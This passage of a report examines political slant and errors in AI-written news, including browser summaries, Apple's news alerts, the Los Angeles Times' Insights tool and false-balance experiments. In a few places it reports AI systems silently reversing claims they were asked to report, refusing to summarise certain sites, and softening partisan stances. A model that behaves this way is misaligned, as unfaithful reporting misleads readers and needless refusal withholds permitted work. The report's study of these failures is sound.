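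The models also wrote all five articles in a single reply, which the open models had to fit within 2,048 tokens, or roughly 300 words per article. A model might have made each article differ from the ones before it, writing one for a policy and the next against it. This could help explain why GPT-4o's articles split so evenly. Because the five articles share a reply, they are also not independent, so the paper's margins of error are probably too narrow.

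Two people checked GPT-4o's scoring on 150 articles and agreed with it almost perfectly, with a kappa of at least 0.96 on every part. All the articles were about immigration, came from one model and used only blunt statements. The check is good evidence that GPT-4o could apply the scoring rules to easy cases, but it does not cover indirect statements or the other 30 topics. The scoring prompt printed in the paper lists a human's judgement of the article's slant among GPT-4o's inputs. If GPT-4o had that judgement during the check, its agreement on overall slant is weak evidence that it can judge slant on its own.

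Other research suggests that the instructions matter a great deal. The models that Kennedy and colleagues tested nearly always wrote a centrist summary when asked for one. Balanced source material alone seems to have much less effect. In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), models summarised equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, and only 4% to 22% of the summaries were centrist. Most of those models produced too many right-leaning summaries, so the left lean in Yoo and Shin's articles does not hold generally.

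An editor who wants an impartial draft should ask for one and explain what impartiality means for the story. For the immigration bill, the editor might name the main positions, say how much space each deserves and tell the model to report the budget office's estimate as an estimate. The editor should avoid words such as "engaging" and "persuasive" in the instructions.

### Turning a short summary into an article

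An earlier study, *Quantifying Generative Media Bias* (Trhlik and Stenetorp, 2024), found a left lean even when the prompt did not mention politics or invite the model to take sides. Trhlik and Stenetorp started with 2,100 articles by human journalists on subjects such as politics, business, religion and guns. They gave nine models a journalist's summary of each article, at most 500 characters long, and asked each model for three 250-word versions, one with no slant specified, one left-wing and one right-wing, for a total of 56,700.

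To measure slant, the researchers used software that estimates how likely an article is to be right-wing or left-wing. They scored each article by subtracting its left-wing probability from its right-wing probability, then subtracted the human article's score from the score of the model's version. For example, if the human article scores 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 and the model's version scores 0.25 − 0.45 = −0.20, the shift is −0.30, which is a move to the left.

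Given the plain request, most models trained to follow instructions shifted to the left, GPT-4 most of all. Models without that training stayed closer to the human articles. Requests for a right-wing article usually produced articles near the centre. Kennedy and colleagues found the same weakness in newer models.

The software was not very accurate. Five language models that the researchers used as a second set of judges labelled only 41% to 56% of test articles correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. Comparing each article with a human-written one cancels errors that affect both equally, but it would not help if the judges tended to read a language model's smooth style as left-wing. The shift was smallest for sports stories, which the researchers included as a control, so style is probably not the whole explanation.

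In one of the study's examples, the human article, written during the Iraq war, reported that US Army recruiters were hiding applicants' police and medical records to meet their quotas. One recruiter explained that nobody wanted to join. Given only a summary of the article and a plain request, Mistral Chat opened its version with a year of protests over "police brutality and institutionalized racism" and presented them as the reason the army was short of recruits. Neither the summary nor the original article mentioned the protests.

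The model had to expand a few lines into 250 words, so it added a political explanation common in its training text. A reporter who gives a model three notes about the Senate vote and asks for 600 words creates the same shortage of material. It is safer to provide more material or accept a shorter article.

### Whether newer models do the same

No one appears to have used 2026 models to repeat Yoo and Shin's experiment. The closest recent evidence suggests that models rarely reverse a political opinion when asked only to report it.

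Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, had 22 model versions summarise documents that each made one central claim. Some of the claims were about politics, morality or unsettled science. Given a plain request, every model reported at least 86.6% of these claims faithfully and silently reversed no more than 6%. Yoo and Shin also tested GPT-4o, one of these models, and it changed the side of 33% of the people it quoted. Keeping track of ten speakers is harder than reporting one claim, but a gap this large suggests that the permission to take sides caused many of the changes.

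The models were much less reliable with claims that their safety training had taught them to avoid, such as social stereotypes and health misinformation. One version of Tulu 3, an open model, silently reversed 46.9% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely did this and was more likely to refuse, which at least alerts the reporter to the problem. Zahraei and colleagues found that larger and more heavily trained models were generally less faithful to claims that conflicted with their training. So a politician's false claim about vaccines may be especially likely to be misquoted, even though fact-checkers need an accurate record of it.

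Asking a model to reason before it writes can make its reporting less faithful. With that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully reported only 30.7% of the political, moral and unsettled scientific claims, and it often treated the document as fiction or satire. Most of the other models stayed reliable on these claims.

Smaller changes of meaning are more common than reversals. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine models, including OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, to improve posts on contested topics while keeping the writer's voice and meaning. They excluded rewritten posts that had changed sides and still found consistent shifts on most topics, for example towards gun control. In their illustrative example, a person who writes that AI "might be a useful tool" in schools ends up urging everyone to "embrace" it, which is on the same side but stronger than what the person wrote.

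Models also tend to remove doubt. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examined news versions of scientific findings and found that models distorted the level of certainty in 44.3% to 75.3% of them, compared with 23.9% for news texts by people. Words like "may" also matter in political stories. If a budget office says a bill "may cost $4 billion" and an article says it "will," the article misreports the office's claim.

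A model may also drop the speaker altogether. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), which tested models on document-based reporting tasks, a senator's opinion about the dangers of TikTok was presented as fact. Checking the quotations won't catch this error, so the editor also has to look for claims without a source.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct the grammar. In a separate experiment with human writers, heavy use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that took no position on the question. A columnist who asks for a light edit should compare the two versions line by line, because the model may have softened the argument while correcting the grammar.

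A newsroom can run the missing experiment itself with old interviews. It would give the model the transcripts, ask for one impartial article at a time and compare every quotation with what the person said. If none of the first 100 quotations has been switched to the opposing side, the true rate of such errors is probably below 3%. Even one such error would be a good reason to have the model leave gaps for quotations and let the reporter paste them in from the transcript.

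## Summarising political news

The evidence in favour of AI is strongest when it summarises a single article. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested the summary features of three web browsers. The summaries were often less partisan than the articles and rarely more so, but most contained at least one sentence that the article did not support. The browsers also toned down praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them.

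### The browser audit

The researchers sampled 1,000 political articles from each of 15 American outlets: five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning. In February and March 2026, a script opened each article in Google Chrome (which uses Gemini), Microsoft Edge (which uses Copilot) and Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. It then requested a summary with the browser's default feature, as an ordinary user would. After removing videos, very short items and articles that at least one browser failed to summarise, the researchers had 13,777 articles and 41,331 summaries.

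The researchers left out two other sites, Breitbart and ZeroHedge, because the browsers consistently declined to summarise them. The audit therefore covers Fox News and MSNBC but not some of the most partisan writing online.

GPT-5.5 split each summary into sentences and compared each sentence with the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% were unverifiable, meaning the article neither supported nor contradicted them. GPT-5.5's labels matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 880 sentences.

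Accuracy had little to do with an outlet's politics. Fox News (79.0%) and the Guardian (79.6%) had the lowest averages, while Reason, a libertarian magazine (87.0%), and MSNBC (85.8%) had the highest. The subject made little difference either, with averages ranging from 80.7% for guns to 85.7% for courts.

### From sentences to whole summaries

A reader usually sees the whole summary, so the chance that it contains any error matters more than the error rate per sentence. The hand-checked summaries averaged about ten sentences. If each sentence has probability *p* of being wrong and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in ten sentences is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10. With *p* = 0.025, about 22% of summaries would contain a sentence that contradicts the article. If unverifiable sentences also count as errors, *p* rises to 0.172 and about 85% of summaries would contain an unsupported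 sentence.

The second estimate can be checked against the audit's own figures. Across the three browsers, an average of 26.5% of summaries were fully accurate, so about 73% contained an unsupported sentence. The table compares the share of fully accurate summaries with the share the formula predicts.

| Browser | Supported sentences | Contradicted sentences | Fully accurate summaries, predicted | Fully accurate summaries, actual |
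|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 1.8% | 29% | 25.3% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 16% | 42.1% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 3.3% | 7% | 12.1% |

Edge had the best rate per sentence, but Comet produced far more summaries without any errors. Comet's errors may be concentrated in fewer summaries, or its summaries may be shorter and so less likely to contain errors. For a reader who sees only one summary, Comet's record is arguably better.

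Xia and colleagues do not report how many summaries contained a contradiction. But the hand-checked sample had 19 contradicted sentences in 90 summaries, so at most 21% of those summaries contained one, which is close to the estimate of 22%.

### What the errors look like

In the same sample, a human annotator found 163 unsupported sentences and sorted them by type. The table combines the contradicted and unverifiable ones.

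| Type of error | Sentences | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attribution | 51 | One activist's details about planned immigration raids become the expectation of "rights advocates and local officials" |
| Overinterpretation | 37 | The article implies that officials removed books because of words related to gender, and the summary states it |
| Inaccurate wording | 27 | Trump "has made few attempts" to win over Nikki Haley's supporters becomes no attempts |
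| Text from elsewhere on the page | 19 | The location of a fire comes from the title of an embedded video |
| Accurate added context | 19 | The summary explains that two stock indexes are Indian |
| Invented claim | 9 | Trump withholds the date of the raids "due to security concerns", a reason the article never gives |
| Correction of the article | 1 | The summary gives the right title for a book that the article misnamed |

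Xia and colleagues describe most of the inaccuracies as minor, which is fair for the added context, the text from elsewhere on the page and the correction. Without those, 124 sentences remain, or about one in seven of the 880. Many of them would matter in a political story. In the raids example, the article attributed the figure of about 200 agents and the plan to start before dawn to one activist. The summary added local officials as a source, which made an activist's warning look like official information.

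The audit also found nine invented claims, in less than 1% of all sentences. Each was in a different summary, so one in ten of the 90 summaries contained an invention. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%.

Even so, summarising an article that is open in a browser is easier than answering news questions by finding sources, as chatbots had to do in the European broadcasters' study. The browser already has the right article, and readers can check the summary against it on the same page.

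### Less slant, but not equally for both parties

GPT-5.2 rated every article and summary on a scale from very left to very right. On average, 30.8% of the slanted articles received a less slanted summary, and only 2.6% of the neutral articles received a slanted one.

GPT-5.2 also rated each text as positive, neutral or negative towards each party. The table shows how often a partisan article received a more neutral summary.

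| Article's stance | Number of articles | Average | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Democratic | 752 | 34.9% | 37% | 38% | 30% |
| Anti-Democratic | 2,136 | 33.3% | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| Pro-Republican | 835 | 41.2% | 53% | 40% | 31% |
| Anti-Republican | 4,203 | 22.6% | 24% | 24% | 20% |

The browsers' summaries kept the full stance of pro-Democratic and anti-Democratic articles about equally often. On average, they kept the full stance of about 59% of pro-Republican articles, compared with about 77% of anti-Republican ones.

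To find out why, Xia and colleagues read 20 articles and their 60 summaries. Praise often came from flattering details or one-sided quotations, which are easy to lose in a summary. Criticism was more often the substance of the article. Articles critical of Republicans tended to be about that criticism throughout, while criticism of Democrats was often a side theme in an article praising Republicans. This explanation fits the figures for both parties, but 20 articles are too few to show how much of the gap it accounts for.

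Rating errors could also produce part of the gap. If GPT-5.2 wrongly rated 2% of the roughly 8,700 neutral articles as pro-Republican and another 2% as anti-Republican, the roughly 175 neutral articles added to each group would make up 21% of the small pro-Republican group but only 4% of the much larger anti-Republican one. If GPT-5.2 then correctly rated their summaries as neutral, the browser would appear to have toned these articles down. The 2% is hypothetical, but the researchers checked GPT-5.2's ratings against human ones on only 25 articles and their summaries, too few to rule out an error rate of that size.

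Comet and Chrome reduced the total numbers of pro-Republican and anti-Republican texts by similar proportions. Comet's summaries included 14% fewer pro-Republican texts than the original articles and 15% fewer anti-Republican ones, and for Chrome the reductions were 22% and 19%. These reductions are much more even than the rates in the table because some articles that had not been pro-Republican received pro-Republican summaries. Edge's reductions were less even, at 44% and 20%.

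The evidence of uneven treatment is therefore strongest for Edge. Errors in rating the articles cannot explain why Edge differed from the other browsers, because all three summarised the same articles. Edge usually introduced its text as a "clear, concise summary", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones.

The direction of the slant also depended on the subject. On immigration, the browsers toned down 36% of right-leaning articles but only 16% of left-leaning ones, and they gave neutral articles a left slant five times as often as a right slant. On Israel and the Middle East, they toned down 45% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones. An editor who wants a browser to summarise stories about an immigration bill should therefore test it on immigration stories.

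*When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024), an earlier study using 20,344 articles on five divisive issues, found that summaries consistently shifted towards the Democrats, most of all on gun control. In the browser audit, however, left-leaning articles about guns lost their slant more often than right-leaning ones. The studies measured slant differently, so the contrast does not prove that the products have changed, but it is a good reason not to assume that the older result still holds.

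Articles that went against their outlet's usual politics were especially likely to lose their slant. The browsers toned down 62% of right-leaning articles in left-leaning outlets, compared with 42% of right-leaning articles in centrist outlets. A conservative guest column in a liberal newspaper is therefore at particular risk, even though the editor may have commissioned it for its opposing view.

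### Whether a calmer summary is a better one

The browsers reduced anger more than any other emotion or slant the researchers measured. Summaries were less angry than the original for 56.1% of the articles that expressed anger, and for 73% when Edge wrote the summary.

There is a good case for leaving partisan and negative language out of summaries. Xia and colleagues cite research linking partisan news to polarisation and negative news to people giving up on news. A reader who wants to know what an immigration bill would do doesn't need a columnist's insults. In addition, 80.3% of the unclear articles received a clearer summary.

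The argument against removing tone and stance from summaries is that they can be part of what an article reports. A writer's choice of words shows how urgent the writer thinks a problem is, and readers can at least easily see the bias in an openly angry article. About 1,000 of the articles in the audit consisted mainly of opinion or personal experience, and removing the stance from such articles removes most of their point. For one article, Comet wrote that the author "argues" that blaming Trump is misleading, while Edge wrote that the article "discusses whether Trump is responsible" before describing the argument in milder terms.

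Anger can also be one of the facts an article reports. GPT-5.2 rated any anger expressed in an article and was not told to exclude the anger of people quoted in it. If residents shout at a senator during a public meeting about the immigration bill, a summary that reads "The senator met residents to discuss the bill" is calm but misdescribes the meeting.

Much of this conflict disappears if the summary attributes the opinion. Suppose a columnist writes, "This disgraceful amnesty spits on everyone who followed the rules." Two summaries are possible:

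- The column discusses the fairness of the immigration bill.
- The columnist argues that the bill is unfair to immigrants who followed the rules.

Both summaries are calm, but only the second states what the columnist thinks. GPT-5.2 rated slant under instructions to ignore views that a text merely describes, so both could count as neutral, and the audit cannot show how often the browsers wrote each kind. The measured reduction in slant may therefore come partly from browsers attributing opinions clearly and partly from their leaving out the columnist's argument.

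Summaries should be able to keep more of the argument. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) presents a summarising method that preserves an article's moral framing, and overall quality did not suffer in the paper's evaluations. For an opinion column, a newsroom can start by telling the model to state the writer's main claim and name the writer.

Shortening an article can also make it more alarming. Of the articles that expressed no fear, 11.7% had summaries that did, and for articles on immigration the figure was 22%. The summaries often dropped qualifications and background while keeping the threat or criticism. One article first reported that firefighters had a fire under control, then explained how it started. Its summaries began with the fire breaking out, which made the same facts more frightening.

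### Several articles, or a single sentence

Summarising several articles together is harder, because the model must also decide how much of each to use. *When Bigger Isn't Better* tested four sets of instructions meant to make such summaries fairer, but only on open models. Some improved the balance between left and right, depending on the model, but none did much to preserve the sources' tone towards the people they mentioned most. The instructions also made the summaries omit more of the people, places and organisations named in the sources. An editor who asks for a balanced summary of five articles on the Senate vote can easily check for omissions by listing the people quoted in the articles and seeing who is missing from the summary.

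One-sentence summaries leave a model almost no room for context. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) examined 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 systems produced from BBC articles. They counted a summary as framed if its wording, emphasis or omissions favoured one interpretation of events. One human-written summary in their data reports a study that found donkey, goat and water buffalo in burgers and sausages on sale in South Africa. One system wrote instead that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal" over meat products, and did not mention the study.

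By this measure, about 53% of the human-written summaries of political news were framed, and nearly all the more capable models had a higher rate. This need not contradict the browser audit, because a framed sentence does not always favour a party. The systems also had only one sentence in which to add the other side or a qualification, while the browsers had about ten.

Three OpenAI models labelled the summaries, and the researchers corrected the results using expert labels for 320 machine-written ones. The correction may not suit human writing, which makes the comparison with human writers less certain. The systems tested are also old, with GPT-4 among the most capable. The result is still a reason to have an editor read every one-line summary of a political story, especially since reading one takes a few seconds.

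### Apple's news alerts

In late 2024, Apple began using AI to shorten the notifications on its newer iPhones, including alerts from news apps. These alerts were already only a line or two long. Pearl (2026), in *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News*, lists several that got political events wrong:

- In November 2024, an alert attributed to the New York Times announced that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been arrested.
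- In January 2025, an alert attributed to the Washington Post announced that Pete Hegseth had been fired, and that the Senate had confirmed Pam Bondi and Marco Rubio to the cabinet. None of this had happened.
- The next day, another alert had the Senate confirming Rubio's replacement as a senator, a choice that belongs to the governor of Florida.

Willison (2024), a software developer's blog post, explains the first error. The newspaper's headline was about the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for Netanyahu, and the model shortened it to "Netanyahu arrested". The model ran on the phone and, as Willison understood it, had about three billion parameters, which is small for a language model. A larger one might make this mistake less often, but the task is risky for any model because a single word can separate a warrant from an arrest, or a nomination from a confirmation. In the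 immigration example, "Senate passes immigration bill" could easily become "Immigration bill becomes law".

The alerts also made the news organisations look responsible for the errors. They appeared to come from the outlets' own apps, next to their logos, as the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* explains. The BBC complained in December 2024, after an alert in its name falsely reported that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing an insurance executive, had shot himself. In January, Apple promised to make the AI's role clearer. Critics said this was not enough, because a label would not correct a false headline. No editor at the BBC or Apple saw the text before readers did. Politico's live AI summaries of political events had raised the same concern inside a newsroom earlier in 2024.

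Apple withdrew the summaries for news and entertainment apps that month. For other apps, it put the summaries in italics and added a warning about possible errors to the settings, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025). Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, wanted the feature kept off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. Neither summarising systems nor human editors can meet that standard. A more practical standard would be an error rate that the outlets named on the alerts would accept.

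Apple's notification summaries for news apps returned in a test version of iOS 26, the next major version of the iPhone's software. Users now had to turn them on, as 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* reports. A warning in red read, "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." Users could also report a bad summary.

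These changes give readers a choice and a warning, but they are not evidence that the summaries became more accurate. Readers have to open the article to verify an alert, and they rely on summaries to avoid doing that. A safer design would show the publisher's headline unchanged, since an editor has already made it short.

AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) later found other problems in Apple's model by having it summarise 200 generated news stories. The summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time when the character was white, 64% when Black, and more than 80% when Hispanic or Asian. Someone who read only the summaries of a series of crime stories could get a false idea of who commits crime, even if every summary was accurate.

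In August 2026, Pearl reported that Apple was negotiating with publishers to supply current news to Siri, its voice assistant. Such deals could give Siri better sources, but they would not prevent mistakes like the Netanyahu alert, which began with an accurate New York Times headline.

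## Presenting opposing views without false balance

A newspaper that wants to show readers the other side of a political column can have a language model write it in seconds. In March 2025 the Los Angeles Times began publishing such replies without an editor reading them first. Within a day it had to remove the replies to a column about the Ku Klux Klan.

### When balance is due

Whether an opposing view belongs in a story depends on what the two sides disagree about. One way to identify the disagreement is to ask what evidence could settle it.

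Some political disputes are over values, and no evidence could settle them. One example is whether an immigration bill should give work permits to people who broke the law. A fair story about such a dispute states each main position in words its supporters would accept and lets the reader decide.

Evidence could settle whether the bill would lower farm workers' wages, but it may not have yet. Suppose one university forecasts a 2% fall over five years and another forecasts no change. A fair story includes both forecasts, the names of the universities, the assumption that makes the forecasts differ, and whether other research favours one. It should not present the forecasts as the two parties' opinions, because readers would then choose between them based on which party they support.

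If a senator claims that the bill lets permit holders vote in national elections, and the text gives them no such right, the claim is false. The story can report the claim if it is newsworthy, but with the correction in the same sentence and not as one side of an open question. The same applies to the claim that human activity has not caused most of the warming since 1950.

An editor often has to separate the factual claims in a political statement from the value judgements before applying this test. "The country can't afford this bill" combines an estimate of the cost, which may be uncertain, with a value judgement that the money should go elsewhere. A columnist can be wrong about the cost and still have a reasonable position on where the money should go.

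The test also lets editors declare an open question closed, and their own politics could influence that decision. Printing the evidence reduces this risk. If editors print that a claim contradicts section 4 of the bill, readers can check section 4 themselves instead of having to trust the newspaper that the claim is false.

### Insights at the Los Angeles Times

Patrick Soon-Shiong, the medical entrepreneur who bought the Los Angeles Times in 2018, blocked it from endorsing Kamala Harris for president in 2024. Three of the six people who researched and wrote its editorials resigned in protest. He wanted the newspaper's famously liberal opinion pages to include more points of view, according to Click2Houston's *Don't like a columnist's opinion?* (2025), an Associated Press report.

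On March 3, 2025, Soon-Shiong announced that the newspaper would put the label "Voices" on opinion columns, reviews and other writing with a point of view, and that some of these articles would have an AI feature called Insights. Readers who pressed a button saw a political label for the article, a summary of its ideas and a list of different views on the topic. Soon-Shiong (2025) wrote in *A letter to readers* that "providing more varied viewpoints supports our journalistic mission".

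Particle, a Californian AI company, helped produce the political labels, and the Los Angeles Times used Perplexity's AI to identify the ideas in each article. No editor or journalist reviewed the results before publication, as TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK* reports. The newspaper told readers that the technology was experimental and asked them to report errors.

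Gustavo Arellano wrote one of the first columns to get the feature. His column marked 100 years since Anaheim removed Klan members from its city council, and argued that the city should remember this. Under the heading "different views on the topic", Insights added a note about how some local histories had described the Klan. Ryan Mac, a New York Times reporter, drew attention to the note, and many people took it as a defence of the Klan. Some readers cancelled their subscriptions. The newspaper removed Insights from the column on March 4 but kept it on other articles.

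Critics accused Soon-Shiong of using the changes to win favour with President Trump. He had already rejected that charge in an interview with his own newspaper in December 2024, and had told Fox News that presenting only one side creates "an echo chamber". In both replies, which came before the Klan note, he defended the feature's aim rather than its results. The Associated Press asked the newspaper's management how readers were responding to Insights and got no answer.

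The managing editor, Hector Becerra, addressed the note at a staff meeting on April 4. He said it "did not defend the KKK", but that its backwards phrasing had led some people to misread it. He was also glad that the newspaper had never launched a separate "bias meter" that Soon-Shiong had wanted. TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter* reports his remarks and adds that Insights was still in use that month. The Los Angeles Times' undated web page *L.A. Times Insights* describes the feature in the present tense, but this is weak evidence of how widely the newspaper still uses it.

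### Two readings of one sentence

The Klan note was a single sentence. The table divides it into four parts.

| Words in the note | What they do |
|---|---|
| "Local historical accounts occasionally frame the 1920s Klan as" | Attribute what follows to other people's accounts, without naming any |
| "a product of ‘white Protestant culture’ responding to societal changes" | Give those accounts' mild explanation of the Klan |
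| "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement" | Complete the accounts' view, but look like a denial when quoted alone |
| "minimizing its ideological threat" | Criticise the accounts for understating the danger |

Arellano defended the note in a column on March 7. He read it as describing how some local histories had played down the Klan, which was the point of his original column, rather than as playing down the Klan itself. He complained that news reports had quoted only part of the note, and he italicized its last four words.

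The grammar supports him. The accounts are the subject of the sentence, so "minimizing" describes them, and the word is a criticism. Without the last four words, the sentence repeats a flattering view of the Klan and doesn't criticize it. Deseret News, a Utah newspaper, relied on a Forbes article that left those words out and treated the rest as the tool's own opinion.

Other critics had seen the whole sentence and still objected. The Present Age, a newsletter, quoted it in full and conceded that it was "not technically wrong", but argued that the Klan does not need a devil's advocate. The heading made this reaction likely, because readers who open a list of "different views" below a column against the Klan expect an objection to the column and will tend to read the first item as one. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Newspaper Owner's AI Bot Defends KKK* also stressed that the tool had tried to offer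 "different views" on a hate group.

If Arellano is right, the note supported his column and was in the wrong place. It would have worked as background if it had put the criticism first: "Some local histories play down the danger of the 1920s Klan by treating it as a product of white Protestant culture." Even then, an editor would want to know which histories, because the note doesn't identify them and a reader can't tell whether they are recent scholarship or pamphlets from the 1920s.

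According to a second note, "critics" thought attention to the Klan distracted from Anaheim's identity as a diverse city. This was closer to a real opposing view, because whether a city should commemorate a shameful episode is a question of values. But these critics were also unnamed. Arellano dismissed the tool's other two notes on his column as "wildly out of context", according to Michael Davis, a researcher who wrote about the case for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025).

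### Counterarguments on less extreme subjects

The Klan column was an unusually hard case. The tool's replies to ordinary political columns were better, though uneven. Matt K. Lewis, a conservative columnist who had called the Trump administration's deportations cruel, told the Associated Press that the replies to his column were "very fair counterpoints".

In one of those replies, limits on birthright citizenship and refugee numbers are "framed as correcting alleged exploitation of immigration loopholes". The words "framed" and "alleged" cast doubt on an argument the tool was supposed to present. A supporter of the policy would more likely argue that the loopholes exist and that closing them protects American workers. After a column about cuts to the federal weather and ocean agency, the opposing view was that Trump's supporters see the cuts as part of shrinking government. That describes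 the policy's aim but gives no reason why this agency should be smaller.

Another reply did not address the argument it was meant to counter. Joan C. Williams, a law professor, wrote that Democrats should connect better with working-class voters. Insights generated the counterargument that conceding on issues such as LGBTQ+ rights would demoralise the party's base. But Williams had praised campaigners who changed their tactics without giving up the goal of full rights, as Walfisz (2025) points out in *The end of the op-ed*. A strength of the same set of replies was that it named James Carville, a Democratic strategist, as someone who wants the party to concentrate on economic messages, so readers can look up what he has written and judge whether the summary is fair.

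### Political labels on articles

Insights rated each article on a five-point scale from left to right. Lewis calls himself a Reagan Republican and once worked for the Daily Caller, a conservative website, but the tool labelled his column "center-left". He was amused and guessed that criticising Trump had been enough to earn the label. It may have been defensible for that one column, but a reader could easily have taken it as a description of Lewis himself.

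Even the best model Kennedy and colleagues tested matched human-assigned labels on only about half of news articles, so wrong labels are likely. AllSides compared its ratings with the newspaper's on 33 articles and placed more than a third of them further left than the newspaper had. It concluded that the newspaper looked more balanced than it was. AllSides was not a neutral judge, because it sells a competing rating tool and had advised the newspaper until the month before the launch. Its comparison also doesn't establish which ratings were right.

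Even accurate labels could do harm. Mariel Garza, who resigned as editorials editor over the blocked endorsement, called the idea an insult to readers' intelligence and thought writers might resent such simple categories. Davis doubted that readers would find the label useful and expected it to drive away people from the other side before they read the article. Benton (2025), in *There's another reason the L.A. Times' AI-generated opinion ratings are bad*, argued that the ratings make it harder for readers to change their minds. For instance, a conservative who might have accepted an argument about housing now has to accept it from the "Center Left". These predictions are plausible, but neither Davis nor Benton tested them on readers.

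The "Voices" label is easier to defend, because whether an article is news or opinion affects how to read it. A line about the writer describes a column's politics better than a point on a scale. For example, "Matt K. Lewis is a Reagan Republican who opposes the administration's deportation policy" includes information that the label "center-left" obscures.

### Experiments on false balance and missing views

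Models do not seem to invent a second side whenever a user doubts an established fact. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested three small open models on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. The questions either asked about an established fact or presented a common myth as the user's own belief, in a neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical tone. An AI judge scored the answers for false balance, and software counted phrases that asserted the scientific consensus, hedged or suggested two equal sides.

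The judge's scores for false balance stayed close to zero however sceptical the user was. When users were strongly sceptical about climate change, Llama used about three times as many phrases asserting the consensus. Qwen used somewhat more of these phrases and softened its tone, while Mistral barely changed.

Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths became weaker when the user was strongly sceptical, although its rebuttals of climate myths had become stronger. After five turns in which the user grew more sceptical about climate change, Llama also stated basic facts less firmly than at the start. Cheon used few questions for this part, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and larger commercial models may behave differently. A newsroom should still test a model on the subject it will cover, because a model that does well on one science may not do well on another.

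A tool that asks for opposing views on every article also puts more pressure on a model to find them than a sceptical reader does. If the instructions require an opposing view and no credible one exists, the model has to refuse, produce something irrelevant or find a fringe position. This may have happened with the Klan column, though the newspaper has not published the tool's instructions.

A narrow question can easily produce the opposite error, leaving out a real view. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) found that models gave balanced reasoning in at most 11% of answers, and usually in none. The prompts asked for yes or no, so the low rate mostly shows that models follow instructions. The explanations they added are better evidence, because these could still have mentioned the other side. On matters of opinion, they often ignored opposing arguments. Models gave more balanced answers on abortion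 and LGBT rights, perhaps because developers train them to be careful with those subjects. The Washington Post had found similar omissions with open questions, when ChatGPT's model usually offered only left-leaning arguments.

Evidence that models write weaker versions of some views comes mainly from Kennedy and colleagues, whose models produced recognisably right-leaning summaries less often than recognisably left-leaning ones. In Yoo and Shin's experiment, a model's stated preferences barely predicted the slant of its articles, so this difference may not reflect the models' preferences.

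None of these experiments tested what Insights did, which was to respond to a finished column. A newsroom could test this with 40 old columns, 20 that editors agree have a credible opposing view and 20 that they agree do not. It would need to count both the credible views a tool misses and the ones it invents. Otherwise, a tool that adds an opposing view to every column could look good despite inventing 20, as could a tool that never adds one and so misses 20.

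### Rules for adding an opposing view

An editor should decide what kind of dispute a column involves before asking a model for a reply, and the instructions should allow the answer "no opposing view needed". The model should also quote the claim it is answering. If Insights had quoted Williams's column this way, an editor could have seen at once that she had not proposed giving up on LGBTQ+ rights.

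A newspaper should attribute every opposing view to a named person or group and cite a source in which they state it. "Critics argue" is not enough, since a model can write it about anything. If nobody can find a real person who holds the view, the newspaper should leave it out.

On factual questions, a sentence should start with what the evidence supports. For the invented claim about voting rights, "A senator said the bill would let permit holders vote, though its text gives them no such right" is accurate, but someone who quotes only the first half spreads the error. "The bill gives permit holders no right to vote, contrary to a senator's claim" is harder to misuse. The Klan note's criticism was in its last four words, which were left out.

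When a dispute is over values, someone who holds the opposing view should check that the reply is the argument they would make. A supporter of the immigration bill would probably reject "Some frame the bill as addressing alleged labour shortages". They might accept "Senator Ruiz, who voted for the bill, argues that a $2,000 fine and a ten-year wait are punishment enough", which gives readers an argument they can disagree with.

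An editor then has to read the result, which takes a minute or two for a few sentences. Matt Hamilton of the newspaper's union doubted that AI analysis "unvetted by editorial staff" would do much for trust in the media. Paul Thornton, a former letters editor for the newspaper's opinion section, thought hiring more journalists would improve the section more. Letters are another source of opposing views, written and signed by people who hold them.

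## Answering readers' questions about politics and elections

An editor can read an AI-written counterargument before printing it, but nobody at a newspaper sees what a chatbot tells a reader who asks whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator or when voter registration closes in Michigan. Outside testers have to collect and score large numbers of these answers to find out how good they are. Three large audits reported fault rates of 45%, 90% and 13.9%. Much of the difference comes from what the auditors asked and what they counted as a fault.

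### The European broadcasters' audit

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The BBC led the study, and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, coordinated it. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and "Who is the Pope?". Eighteen broadcasters translated them into their own languages, and each of the 22 asked the assistants to use its own reports where possible.

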